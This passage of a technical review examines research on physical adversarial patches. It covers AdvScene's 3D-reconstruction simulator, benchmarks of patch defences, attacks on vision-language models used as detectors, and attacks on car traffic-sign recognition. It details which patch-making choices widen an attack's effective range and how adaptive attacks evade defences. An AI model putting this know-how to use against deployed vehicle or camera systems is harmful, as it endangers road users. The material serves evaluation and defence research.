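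The method needs a static scene and photographs that cover it well. Kerbl and colleagues found that it produced coarse, smeared shapes where coverage was poor. If the photographs leave out whole viewing directions, it can also get a surface's basic colour completely wrong.

### Attaching the patch

Yuan and Zhang start with a single attacked image, called the anchor view, in which software has drawn the patch on the object. Many arrangements of Gaussians could reproduce that image, including some in which the patch floats in front of the object and looks right only from the anchor position.

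AdvScene's embedding method, Adversarial Patch-to-Scene Embedding (APSE), reuses the Gaussians already forming the surface under the patch, changing only their colour and opacity. Because these Gaussians are often too sparse for a detailed pattern, APSE also adds a dense layer of new ones. It fits a plane to the visible surface, places the new Gaussians on that plane, and limits how far they can move along the surface or away from it. These limits matter most for thin objects such as road signs, where a small depth error could put the patch behind the sign.

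APSE then minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Patch match | Differences from the attacked image inside the patch, in the anchor view |
| Scene preservation | Changes outside the patch, in the anchor view |
| Colour in other views | Colour changes outside the area where the patch should appear |
| Opacity in other views | Stray material outside that area, such as a floating layer |
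| Surface attachment | Movement of the new Gaussians away from the surface |

Yuan and Zhang tested these components by removing them one at a time. Without the new Gaussians, the average error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. Leaving the original surface Gaussians unchanged raised it to 0.180, so both groups help reproduce the pattern.

The evidence for the other components is weaker. Removing the losses for other views raised the depth error in those views only from 0.124 to 0.127. Removing the scene-preservation loss lowered the error outside the patch from 0.028 to 0.001, although the loss is meant to keep that error low. The published figure may be a mistake, or the loss may not work as intended. These tests measured only image and depth errors, so they don't show which components affect whether an attack succeeds.

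### The operational envelope

A single success rate doesn't tell a tester where a patch works. Yuan and Zhang therefore define its operational envelope as the set of viewing conditions in which it succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

Θ contains all the conditions tested, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds in condition θ and 0 if it fails. Each condition consists of nine numbers. Three give the camera's orientation (yaw, pitch and roll), three give its position relative to the object (distance, direction around it and elevation), and three give the zoom, horizontal shift and vertical shift of the image.

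Suppose one patch always works within 2 metres and never beyond, while another works half the time at every distance up to 4 metres. If half the test images come from within 2 metres, both patches have a success rate of 50%, even though only the second can affect a camera 3 metres away.

In their large tests, Yuan and Zhang explore the envelope by varying one of the nine numbers at a time. They use 91 values for each number and three slightly different versions of each view, which makes 2,457 renders per scene. This leaves most combinations untested. A patch that works at twice the anchor distance, and separately at an angle of 40°, might fail when the two are combined. Testing every combination of five values for each number would take almost two million renders per scene.

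### Photographs and renders from the same positions

For the physical check, Yuan and Zhang used seven objects: three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. Scenes averaged about 305 images. They photographed the clean object, built the model and optimised a patch to make a Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier, give the object a chosen wrong label.

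The researchers then printed the patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from many positions. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the patched model from there. For comparison, they made an image-plane overlay by warping the flat patch and pasting it onto a render of the clean scene. The overlay and AdvScene therefore used the same patch, background and camera position.

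The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of images that the classifier gave the chosen wrong label:

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
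| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All images | All images | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Yuan and Zhang measure consistency by subtracting the difference between the digital and physical rates from 100%. By this measure, AdvScene's overall consistency is 99.30% and the overlay's is 93.54%.

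### Errors that cancel in the average

The overlay scores 93.54% because its overall success rate differs from the printed patch's by only 6.46 points, but that difference is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. In close, steep views, the overlay predicts a success rate of 59.85%, while the printed patch achieved 0.19%. Within 1 metre, the overlay's prediction is also 27 points too high between 15° and 45°. In the other six ranges, it is 2 to 16 points too low.

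Averaging the consistency scores of the eight ranges prevents errors in different ranges from cancelling out. The overlay then scores 81.0% and AdvScene 93.7%, for average errors of 19.0 and 6.3 points. These averages were calculated from the published rates, with each range weighted equally. AdvScene is still clearly better, but cancelling errors raise its 99.30% score too.

The overall score can even rank the two methods in the wrong order. If each range had contained the same number of images, the average success rate would have been 39.3% for the printed patch, 42.1% for the overlay and 43.2% for AdvScene. The overlay would have appeared more accurate than AdvScene, although its average error within each range is three times as large.

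AdvScene is also much better at showing which conditions favour the attacker. Over the eight ranges, Spearman's rank correlation with the physical results is 0.86 for AdvScene and 0.07 for the overlay. Much of the overlay's poor result comes from the close, steep range. Without that range, the correlations are 0.79 for AdvScene and 0.61 for the overlay.

Yuan and Zhang suggest that the overlay fails in close, steep views because the pasted patch keeps its front-on appearance. But between 1 and 3 metres, the printed patch succeeded in 66.89% of views at 45° or more, the highest physical rate in the table, so steep angles alone can't explain the failure at close range. The mix of objects may differ between the two ranges, but the paper doesn't report results by object.

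That uncertainty matters because the sample is smaller than the image count suggests. The seven scenes have about 2,135 images in total, and a rate of 0.19% would be consistent with one success in about 526 images. But those images show at most seven objects, and neighbouring views of the same object are not independent trials.

The comparison also leaves open whether a better overlay would work. A perspective transform based on the correct corners exactly reproduces the slant of a flat patch on a flat surface, and REAP uses this kind of transform for many signs. If the overlay kept the patch looking front-on, it was cruder than REAP's renderer, so its failure is weak evidence against REAP. Adding a correctly slanted overlay to the test would show how much of AdvScene's advantage comes from the three-dimensional model.

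### Larger errors beyond 3 metres

At distances of 3 metres or more, AdvScene considerably overestimates the patch's success rate. It predicts 42.17% in nearly head-on views, compared with 24.70% for the printed patch, and 34.79% at angles between 15° and 45°, compared with 20.24%. The overlay underestimates the rate in both angle ranges, but its results are closer to the physical ones than AdvScene's are.

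Yuan and Zhang attribute these errors to distant objects covering fewer pixels, which makes mistakes in the model or camera position matter more. A real camera may also blur a small printed pattern more than the renderer does, though they did not test this.

The distant images barely affect AdvScene's overall score because there were so few of them. If the eight ranges include all the images, the published rates and averages imply that no more than about 12% were taken from 3 metres or farther. If more had been taken from those distances, the overall agreement would probably have been lower.

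The results strongly support AdvScene within 3 metres, where its average error over the six ranges is 3.1 points, against 21.5 for the overlay, and its largest error is 5.3 points. Yuan and Zhang therefore focus their later tests on near and medium distances. However, they chose the 3-metre limit after seeing the results from the seven scenes, so AdvScene's accuracy within it needs to be confirmed on new scenes.

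Three metres is also very close for a road sign. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in about a fifth of a second, so it has to recognise the sign from much farther away. AdvScene's physical evidence is therefore weakest at the distances that matter most for driving.

### Agreement on individual images

Two tests can have the same success rate in a given range and still disagree about which images fool the classifier. At the overall rates of 45.26% and 45.96%, two unrelated tests would agree on about half the images by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

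$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of matching results and p_e is the share expected by chance. κ would be about 0.80 if the photographs and renders matched in 90% of cases, and about zero if they matched in 50%. AdvScene's consistency score would be 99.30% in both cases.

Yuan and Zhang don't report this measure, although they have a render to match every photograph. In robotics, *SceneRig* (2026) does. It compares 100 real attempts at robot tasks with attempts in reconstructed scenes, and reports the agreement for each attempt as well as the average success rates.

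Another robotics study shows why comparing average scores isn't enough. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), average scores correlated with the real robot's at 0.51 in a default reconstruction and 0.90 in an authored one. But the measure of disagreement about the stage at which attempts failed fell only from 48.5 to 42.0.

For the same reason, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) judges simulators mainly by whether they preserve the ranking of robot-control models and the pattern of their failures under different disturbances. AdvScene's physical check compares success rates under different viewing conditions, but it uses only one classifier and one attack method, so it can't show whether AdvScene ranks models or attacks correctly.

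### Tests on 87 more scenes

Yuan and Zhang then used existing photographs to reconstruct 59 scenes from CO3D, a dataset of everyday objects photographed from many sides, and 28 from Waymo's driving data. They tested attacks on these scenes entirely digitally. In the CO3D scenes, they tried to make classifiers produce a chosen label or any wrong label, and to hide objects from detectors. In the Waymo scenes, they tried only to hide traffic signs. The classifiers were ViT, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and the detectors were YOLOv8 and RT-DETR.

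For hiding attacks and attacks that aimed for any wrong label, the team measured attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. This removes failures that would have happened anyway. However, the default patch covers 20% of the object and the team did not test a plain patch, so some of the gain may come from blocking part of the object from view.

On CO3D, attacks usually worked best near the anchor view and weakened as the camera moved away or turned. Attacks aimed at a particular label worked over the narrowest range of views. Rolling the camera had little effect because it only rotates the image. Zooming in helped until the gain levelled off or the object's surroundings left the picture. Larger patches usually did better than small ones but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Round and square patches performed similarly.

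These envelopes are narrow partly because the team optimised each patch on a single photograph with random changes, whereas REAP's attacker used 5 or 50 photographs per class. An attacker could also prepare the patch with a three-dimensional model, as *Enhancing real-world adversarial patches through 3D modeling of complex target scenes* (2022) did before testing its patch digitally and physically. The CO3D results show that success in one view is a poor predictor of success in others, but they don't show how wide an envelope a better-prepared attacker could achieve.

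The patches also transferred poorly between scenes. When the team optimised a patch on one object and tested it on others of the same kind, such as a different book, the success rate fell almost to the level without a patch. An attacker who used several scenes during optimisation might do better.

In the Waymo scenes, the envelopes were lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way can give a clearer view of the patch, while moving it the other way makes the patch look more slanted or pushes it towards the edge of the picture. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also responded differently to the same view changes, so an envelope measured on one detector may not apply to another.

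The Waymo results have less physical support than the CO3D ones. Yuan and Zhang give distances as multiples of the anchor distance rather than in metres, but a car's camera rarely comes within 3 metres of a roadside sign. Most of these views are therefore probably outside the range in which AdvScene matched the printed patches.

### Moving the camera away from the car's route

A car records a street from a narrow path, so few photographs cover the views rendered when the virtual camera moves sideways. Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects the renders in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, using streets that cars had driven more than once. They built each model from one set of drives and compared its renders with photographs taken from another lane.

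With ordinary Gaussian splatting, image quality fell from 21.36 decibels for views near the original route to 16.37 for views from the other lane. The scale is logarithmic, so the average squared error roughly tripled. Newer methods still have difficulty with large shifts. In tests on Waymo scenes, *EVolSplat4D* (2026) reports that its own model's rendered background became less reliable when the camera moved 3 metres sideways.

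Reconstruction errors can strongly affect detectors even without a patch. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) ran three detectors on street photographs and on renders from the same positions, made with neural radiance fields, an older reconstruction method. FCOS3D lost more than half its mean average precision on the renders, while BEVFormer lost much less. Agreement between detections in the photographs and the renders also decreased with distance.

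Attack gain doesn't fully correct for this problem. If a detector misses a sign in 10% of real photographs but in 40% of clean renders, the largest possible gain is 90 points in the photographs but only 60 in the renders. Yuan and Zhang's physical check can't show how large this effect is, because it used a classifier, not a detector. Repeating the check with YOLOv8 and real road signs, at distances of 5 to 30 metres, would be a much better test of the Waymo results.

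### Which patch designs widened the envelope

Yuan and Zhang also compared methods of making patches, using the attack that aims for a chosen label on CO3D. The largest improvement came from Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises the patch over random changes to the image. They tested four strengths, which also differed in colour changes, blur and compression:

| EOT strength | Rotation | Shift | Change of size | Effect on the envelope |
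|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | Almost no success away from the anchor view |
| Weak | Up to 5° | Up to 3 pixels | 0.95 to 1.05 times | Slightly wider |
| Strong (the default) | Up to 20° | Up to 12 pixels | 0.7 to 1.25 times | Much wider |
| Very strong | Up to 30° | Up to 18 pixels | 0.6 to 1.4 times | No consistent further gain |

Geometric changes alone were nearly as effective as the full set when the viewing angle varied, but less effective over changes in distance. Optimising only for blur, noise and compression, or only for low camera resolution, did almost nothing. This is partly because the test moves the camera and changes the zoom but doesn't vary focus, motion blur or compression. Optimising for these effects might be more useful against a real camera.

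The same problem affects the non-printability score, a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. Changing its weight from 0 to 0.5 made no consistent difference to the envelope. But AdvScene takes the patch's colours from the digital image, so unprintable colours don't make a patch less effective in the test. The penalty didn't noticeably weaken the digital attack, but the test can't show whether it would help a printed one.

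The total variation penalty, which makes the patch smoother, gave small gains in some views. Limiting the size of the pixel changes had little effect. Yuan and Zhang conclude that an attacker could make a patch less conspicuous without shrinking its envelope much, though they did not test whether people found these patches harder to notice.

### Light, printing and the cost of a scene

AdvScene does not model the printer, although Biton and colleagues found that patches lost most of their effect when printed. This omission did little harm at close range in the physical check, where the printed patch succeeded slightly more often than the rendered one within 1 metre and 15° of head-on. This result may depend on the printer and on the default patches, which the team had optimised to use printable colours and withstand random colour changes.

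The reconstruction also preserves the lighting in the original photographs. Yuan and Zhang didn't test changes in shadows, weather or reflections. *R-PGA* (2026) uses a relightable form of Gaussian splatting to make adversarial camouflage, so a future version of AdvScene might vary the lighting. Its results would still need to be compared with printed patches photographed in each kind of light.

AdvScene is limited to flat patches in mostly static scenes. It doesn't cover a patch on a moving person's shirt, a screen that changes its pattern, or an adversarial object with an unusual shape. It also tests models on separate images, so it can't show whether a car would miss a sign for long enough to drive past it.

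AdvScene needs clean photographs of each new site from many positions to reconstruct the scene. Testing another patch there then requires only a new embedding and new renders. REAP covers far more streets but has only one view of each sign. Yuan and Zhang group REAP with real captures, but they state in their appendix that it inserts patches into photographs, so it can't serve as a physical check on AdvScene's renders.

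## Comparing defences and model types under one protocol

Researchers also use pasted patches to compare defences, which are methods for keeping a model working when a patch is in view. However, a defence may respond to signs of the pasting instead of the patch itself. It would then perform well in the digital test but fail against a printed patch.

### What APRICOT's patch detectors learned

Braunegg and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2019, when they trained detectors on pasted patches and tested them on photographs of printed ones. They trained a version of Faster R-CNN that they had not used to make the APRICOT patches to draw a box around any patch. They made the training images by pasting patches of several shapes into COCO photographs at random positions, sizes and angles. Some training sets contained adversarial patches, and a control set contained patches of random noise.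 Half of the detectors learned to find only patches, and the rest also learned to find everyday objects.

These are the average precision (AP) scores on the photographs, at an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Patches in the training images | Trained on patches and everyday objects | Trained on patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, full strength | 0.943 | 0.739 |
| Adversarial, varied strength | 0.937 | 0.615 |
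| Random noise | 0.936 | 0.478 |

The best detector reached 0.943. The one trained on noise scored only 0.007 lower, although it had never seen an adversarial pattern. Braunegg and colleagues conclude that a patch's shape, colour and strong texture are enough to detect it. These detectors had therefore learned mostly what patches look like and very little about what makes them adversarial.

For detectors trained only on patches, however, adversarial training patches gave a large advantage, 0.739 against 0.478. A detector also trained on everyday objects can probably rule them out and treat almost any remaining bright, busy shape as a patch. Without that training, it needs to learn more precisely what patches look like.

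The test used real photographs, so the best detectors can't have relied mainly on the edges left by digital pasting. But Braunegg and colleagues don't report the same detectors' scores on pasted patches, so we don't know how much performance drops when patches are printed instead. They also didn't test harmless prints, such as posters. The detectors' most confident false alarms were mostly on colourful, highly textured objects, so they might well flag a poster too.

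### Kinds of defence and the flaws they can exploit

Find-and-mask defences locate the patch and paint over it before the detector processes the image. Some use a model trained on examples of patches. Others look for a statistical sign such as entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of pixels with value i. A window of one colour has an entropy of 0, a window that is half black and half white has 1, and a window in which 256 values are equally common has 8. The Jedi defence masks high-entropy regions and fills them in from their surroundings.

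Smoothing defences leave the patch in place but weaken its pattern. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ and tones down the areas with the largest differences.

Adversarial training changes the detector itself, as in the REAP experiments. The attacker can respond by making a new patch against the hardened detector, and the defender can then train on that patch. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) studies several rounds of this process on YOLOv10.

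A pasted patch is often crisper than the photograph around it, and a model trained to find patches can learn to spot its outline or the mismatch in sharpness. Defences based on entropy or smoothing benefit from fine detail in the patch that printing and distance would reduce. An adversarially trained detector can adapt to how the software draws patches, as could happen with REAP's renderer.

A simulation can also make a defence look worse than it is. If digitally pasted patches are much stronger than printed ones, a defence that could work against printed patches may fail completely in the simulation.

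### Eleven defences on the same images

The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues tests 11 defences on a shared set of images. The team used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches. They ran eight of the attacks on every detector and the other five on only one or two. They then pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from COCO and INRIA-Person, a set of pedestrian pictures, which gave 94,000 images. Nearly all the patches are meant to hide people, and the software puts one on every person in each photograph. The newest detector, YOLOv7, dates from 2022.

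The main score is the AP for people at an IoU of 0.5, after the defence has processed the image. These are the results for nine of the defences, in per cent:

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | AP on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | Rebuilds the image with a network trained on clean pictures and looks for what it rebuilds badly | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
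| PAD | Looks for segments that stand out from their surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained on patches | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Adyolo | Adds a "patch" class to a YOLO detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | Uses a model trained to outline patches | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | Looks for high entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
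| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | Uses a text-guided image generator | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

The first three averages are within 0.6 points of one another, too close to rank. NutNet has a clearer lead in the worst case. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

NutNet had the best overall average, but it slightly reduced performance on YOLOv7, the newest detector and the one that least needed a defence. Under attack, YOLOv7 had an AP of 65.14 without a defence, 63.66 with NutNet and 56.53 with DIFFender.

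Zheng and colleagues found that smoothing could not remove patches that attackers had already made smooth with a total variation penalty, so they used LGS only to find the patches, which they then filled in as with the other defences. The table therefore compares ways of finding and masking patches, and does not show how smoothing or adversarial training like REAP's would rank.

### Finding the patch is not the same as saving the detection

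Zheng and colleagues also measured how well each defence's mask overlaps the true patch, using two scores. One pools the pixels from all the images before calculating the IoU, and the other averages the IoUs of the individual images. If a defence perfectly masks a 9,000-pixel patch in one image and misses a 1,000-pixel patch in another, the pooled score is 0.90 but the average is 0.50. The pooled score gives more weight to large patches, which benefits defences that mask them well.

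NAPGuard drew the most accurate masks, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. For one attack, PAD's pooled overlap was 24% and SAC's was 21%, yet AP was 74 with PAD and 49 with SAC. A mask that spills onto the background does little damage, whereas one that leaves part of the patch uncovered may not stop the attack. A benchmark that scores only patch-finding, as in the APRICOT experiment, can therefore rank defences wrongly.

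Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, were the hardest to remove. Against one such attack, the six defences changed AP by −6 to +10 points. But these patches were also weak, since undefended AP was 73.48, compared with 36.57 for one of the stronger conventional attacks.

Training data made a large difference to NAPGuard. Zheng and colleagues retrained it and tested it on pasted patches from an attack left out of the training. Its AP rose from 52.21 to 73.16 with the benchmark's own training images, but fell to 43.85 with the APRICOT photographs. They see this as a weakness of APRICOT. However, APRICOT is much smaller than the benchmark's training set, and its patches are not on people. The benchmark's training images were also made with the same pasting method as the test images. Testing both retrained versions on photographs of printed patches would show whether this shared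 method explains part of the gain.

### Attackers who know the defence

In the main results, the attacker knows the detector but ignores the defence. Zheng and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows both. They reused attacks from the original papers for five defences and designed their own for the others. Against Adyolo and NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the loss to optimise the patch to both fool the detector and evade the defence. Against LGS, they rewarded smooth patches.

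SAC failed easily and PAD remained fairly robust, but PAD's result is hard to interpret. The team could not calculate gradients through the large segmentation model that PAD relies on, so their only countermeasure was to favour patches that blend in with their surroundings. The same problem, gradient obfuscation, arose with REAP. An attack that estimates the gradients from repeated trials would be a better test.

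Jedi and Zmask are robust for a more convincing reason. Jedi looks for high entropy and Zmask for strong activity inside the detector, and Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch without these properties loses much of its ability to fool the detector.

The remaining two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, meaning they have a mathematical guarantee for patches within stated limits, such as a maximum size or number. On YOLOv3 with one patch per person, they reached APs of 68.50 and 69.16, compared with 87.42 for NutNet. However, their guarantee covers any attack within the limits, while NutNet's score applies only to the patch the team tested.

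DISPATCH, a newer defence based on an image generator, is not in the benchmark. Ma and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier defences on two benchmarks and in real scenes.

### The check with printed patches

To test the patches physically, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of them and captured 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro at five light levels, distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, and angles from −90° to 90°. AP rose from 60% in the nearest frames to 85% in the farthest, so the attacks weakened with distance. Defences did worst within 30° of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. In brighter light, the attacks were weaker and the defences did better.

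The team concludes that defences that work digitally generally work in print as well. LGS and NAPGuard, for example, removed printed patches. PAD was an exception, with almost the highest digital average but a lower rank than several other defences in the physical test. It still found the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and masked them too, so the detector missed the people.

Something about the people or backgrounds in the new frames must have caused PAD to fail; how the software drew the patches had little to do with it. PAD lowered AP by only 1.3 points on the benchmark's clean photographs, so it can't have masked many people there. Running PAD on frames of the same people without patches would show whether the printed patch contributed to the failure.

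The 540 frames cover 30 patches, an average of 18 each. Five light levels and three distances make 15 combinations, so the team can't have tested each patch at several angles in all of them. Frames of the same patch are also not independent. For a success rate near 70%, 540 independent frames would give a margin of error of about 4 points, but 30 independent patches would give about 16. Comparisons between defences are more precise than this because every defence processed the same frames.

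Zheng and colleagues plot each defence's physical scores but do not report a rank correlation with the digital scores. Their claim that the two generally agree is plausible, but one of the top three defences in the digital tests fell out of the top three in the physical tests, which is a serious error for anyone using the benchmark to choose a defence.

### Defences against adversarial clothes

*PBCAT* (2025) points out that most defences target only patches, the simplest kind of physical attack. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences against shirts and trousers covered entirely in an adversarial pattern. They optimised the pattern on a 3D model of a person, then printed it on cloth and filmed two people turning around in the clothes. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, they published both sets of scores in full.

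These are the results on Faster R-CNN for clothes made to defeat three versions of the detector at once. A good defence has a high AP and a low attack success rate (ASR), which here is the share of frames in which the detector missed the person.

| Defence | Method | Digital AP | Physical ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.19% | 96.09% |
| Jedi | Masks areas of high entropy | 17.24% | 87.50% |
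| Adversarial training | Trains on faint changes to whole images | 11.08% | 64.84% |
| FNC | Limits unusually strong features inside the detector | 3.71% | 98.44% |
| UDF | Adds a trained border to the image | 1.65% | 81.25% |
| LGS | Smooths abrupt changes | 1.19% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | Filters areas with high entropy and abrupt changes | 0.76% | 69.53% |
| SAC | Masks patches with a trained model | 0.60% | 96.09% |
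| NAPGuard | Masks patches with a trained detector | 0.60% | 96.09% |
| APE | Limits unusual features where it suspects a patch | 0.36% | 94.53% |

Jedi was the best defence in the digital test but fifth in the physical test. Against another set of clothes, made to defeat the adversarially trained detector, it ranked first digitally and last physically, where the ASR was 83.59% with Jedi and 67.97% with no defence. Zhang and colleagues attribute Jedi's good digital scores to unrealistic rendering, but they did not test this explanation by changing the rendering. The gap between Jedi's digital and physical results is still the clearest sign so far of a defence benefiting from a flaw in a simulation. Jedi may also have masked parts of the real wearers, as PAD did.

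Only adversarial training did better than IDBD in the physical test, although IDBD's AP of 0.76% in the digital test suggested that it was useless. Across the nine defences, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.33 (calculated from the published scores), and random rankings would reach a value this high about one time in five. Seven of the nine digital scores are below 4%, so the digital attack was too strong to separate the defences properly.

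The physical sample is also small. All the published rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per set of clothes, from only two wearers. Even so, the 23-point gap between Jedi and adversarial training is unlikely to be noise, since both processed the same frames.

### Detectors and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction. Asked to locate a person, it can write out the coordinates of a box. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared five such models with six detectors. Each of the five has at most 4 billion parameters, which makes it a candidate for running on board a robot or vehicle.

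The team made one white-box patch for each model, using 1,324 photographs that each show one person, and tested it on 331 others. Software pasted the patch onto the centre of the person, and its sides were half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box.

Detectors and vision-language models are hard to compare because detectors give each box a confidence score and vision-language models usually don't. Liang and colleagues therefore check only whether a reported box overlaps the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. To control for the patch covering part of the body, they first paste in a plain grey square of the same size. They then take the people the model still finds and report the share it misses with the patch, called the conditional attack success rate (cASR). REAP's success rate lacks this plain-patch control.

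The cASR ranged from 9.2% to 57.7% for the vision-language models and from 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors. Liang and colleagues conclude that replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not necessarily make a system safer, and the overlap supports this. The exact order depends heavily on the confidence threshold, which only the detectors have:

| Detector | cASR at a threshold of 0.1 | At the default threshold | At the highest threshold tested |
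|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% (0.5) | 83.8% (0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% (0.5) | 67.9% (0.7) |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% (0.5) | 68.6% (0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% (0.3) | 23.1% (0.4) |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% (0.3) | 81.2% (0.4) |
| Grounding DINO Base | 3.6% | 54.9% (0.3) | 77.4% (0.4) |

At a threshold of 0.1, both versions of Grounding DINO are harder to fool than every vision-language model in the test, but at 0.3 they are about as easy to fool as the two weakest of those models. A low threshold lets a detector report many boxes, and one good box is enough to count as finding the person. The cASR doesn't penalise false boxes, so choosing a threshold fairly would also require counting false alarms.

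### How the models fail

Liang and colleagues divide the failures into three types. In an omission the model returns no valid box, in a substitution it draws the box around the patch, and in a displacement it puts the box somewhere else. The YOLO detectors failed mostly by omission, as did PaliGemma 2-3B and InternVL3-2B, two vision-language models that begin their answer with a special token announcing a box. The patch suppresses that token, so no box follows. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text and almost always produced a box, though sometimes in the wrong place.

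They argue that omissions are less dangerous because the rest of the system can detect them. That is true if the system has already detected the person. But when a car scans an empty-looking road, the normal output is also no box, so an omission would be just as hard to detect.

The three models that output plain coordinates had the lowest cASRs of the five, from 9.2% to 20.1%, but the attack may not have suited them. It lowered the probability of the token that opens the box, which has little effect on a model that outputs a box anyway. An attack on the coordinates might work better. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one attack goal.

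Changing the instruction also changed the results, even with the same patch. Rewording it raised the cASR of MiniCPM-V 4.6, the hardest model to fool, from 9.2% to as much as 42.7%. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, other wordings lowered the cASR from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%. A score from a single instruction is therefore a poor measure of a model's robustness.

Liang and colleagues did not print or photograph any of their patches. The word "physical" in their title refers to the kind of attack they have in mind, and they optimised the patches for printable colours, small rotations and slight changes in brightness. The study's only adversarial patterns on real clothing come from an existing set of photographs of people wearing shirts designed to fool older detectors. In the 41 test photographs from that set, every model detected at least 95% of the wearers before the team added its own patch.

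## Commercial traffic sign recognition

A production car's traffic sign recognition system runs a detector on the camera's video, combines the results across frames, and then shows a sign to the driver or passes it to the software that controls the car. A patch can therefore fool the detector in most frames without changing what the dashboard shows, or fool it only briefly and still leave a false sign there.

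### Why a car can stop for a sign its detector keeps missing

Most driving software tracks objects across frames. Baidu's Apollo, for example, is set to start tracking an object after four consecutive detections and drop it after six consecutive misses. If a patch hides a sign in 60% of frames at random, the chance of six misses in a row starting at any given frame is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of tracking on published stop-sign attacks. They printed the attacked signs, filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured rates. At speeds where the car stopped reliably for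 a clean sign, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line, although the strongest had an average frame-level success rate of 71.2%.

The average attack success rate of 71.2% is inflated. Beyond 20 metres, the detector (YOLO v2) did not find even a clean sign, so attacks at the five farthest ranges were counted as almost always successful. The average over the four nearer ranges is 35%.

The attacks were also weak at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, it needed about 15 metres to brake, and YOLOv3 still detected one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Wang, Luo and colleagues then optimised new patches for the distances that matter for braking. With these patches, the car using YOLOv5 at 35 mph crossed the line in 100% of runs, up from 0%, although the frame-level rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. Another patch had a higher frame-level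 rate, 71.2%, but never made the car cross the line.

Deleting detections independently probably made the original attacks look weaker than they were. Real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a long run of misses makes a tracker drop a sign.

### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, moved from simulation to production cars. They tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which four, and call the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, which makes five functions to attack.

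The team used three hiding attacks: RP2 (Eykholt et al.), SIB (Zhao et al., 2019) and FTE (Jia et al., 2022). None had public code, so the team reimplemented them, and the new versions performed somewhat differently from the originals. They generated each attack against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, hoping it would transfer to the unknown software in the cars. Testing the resulting six attacks on five functions gave 30 combinations, and they ran each three times.

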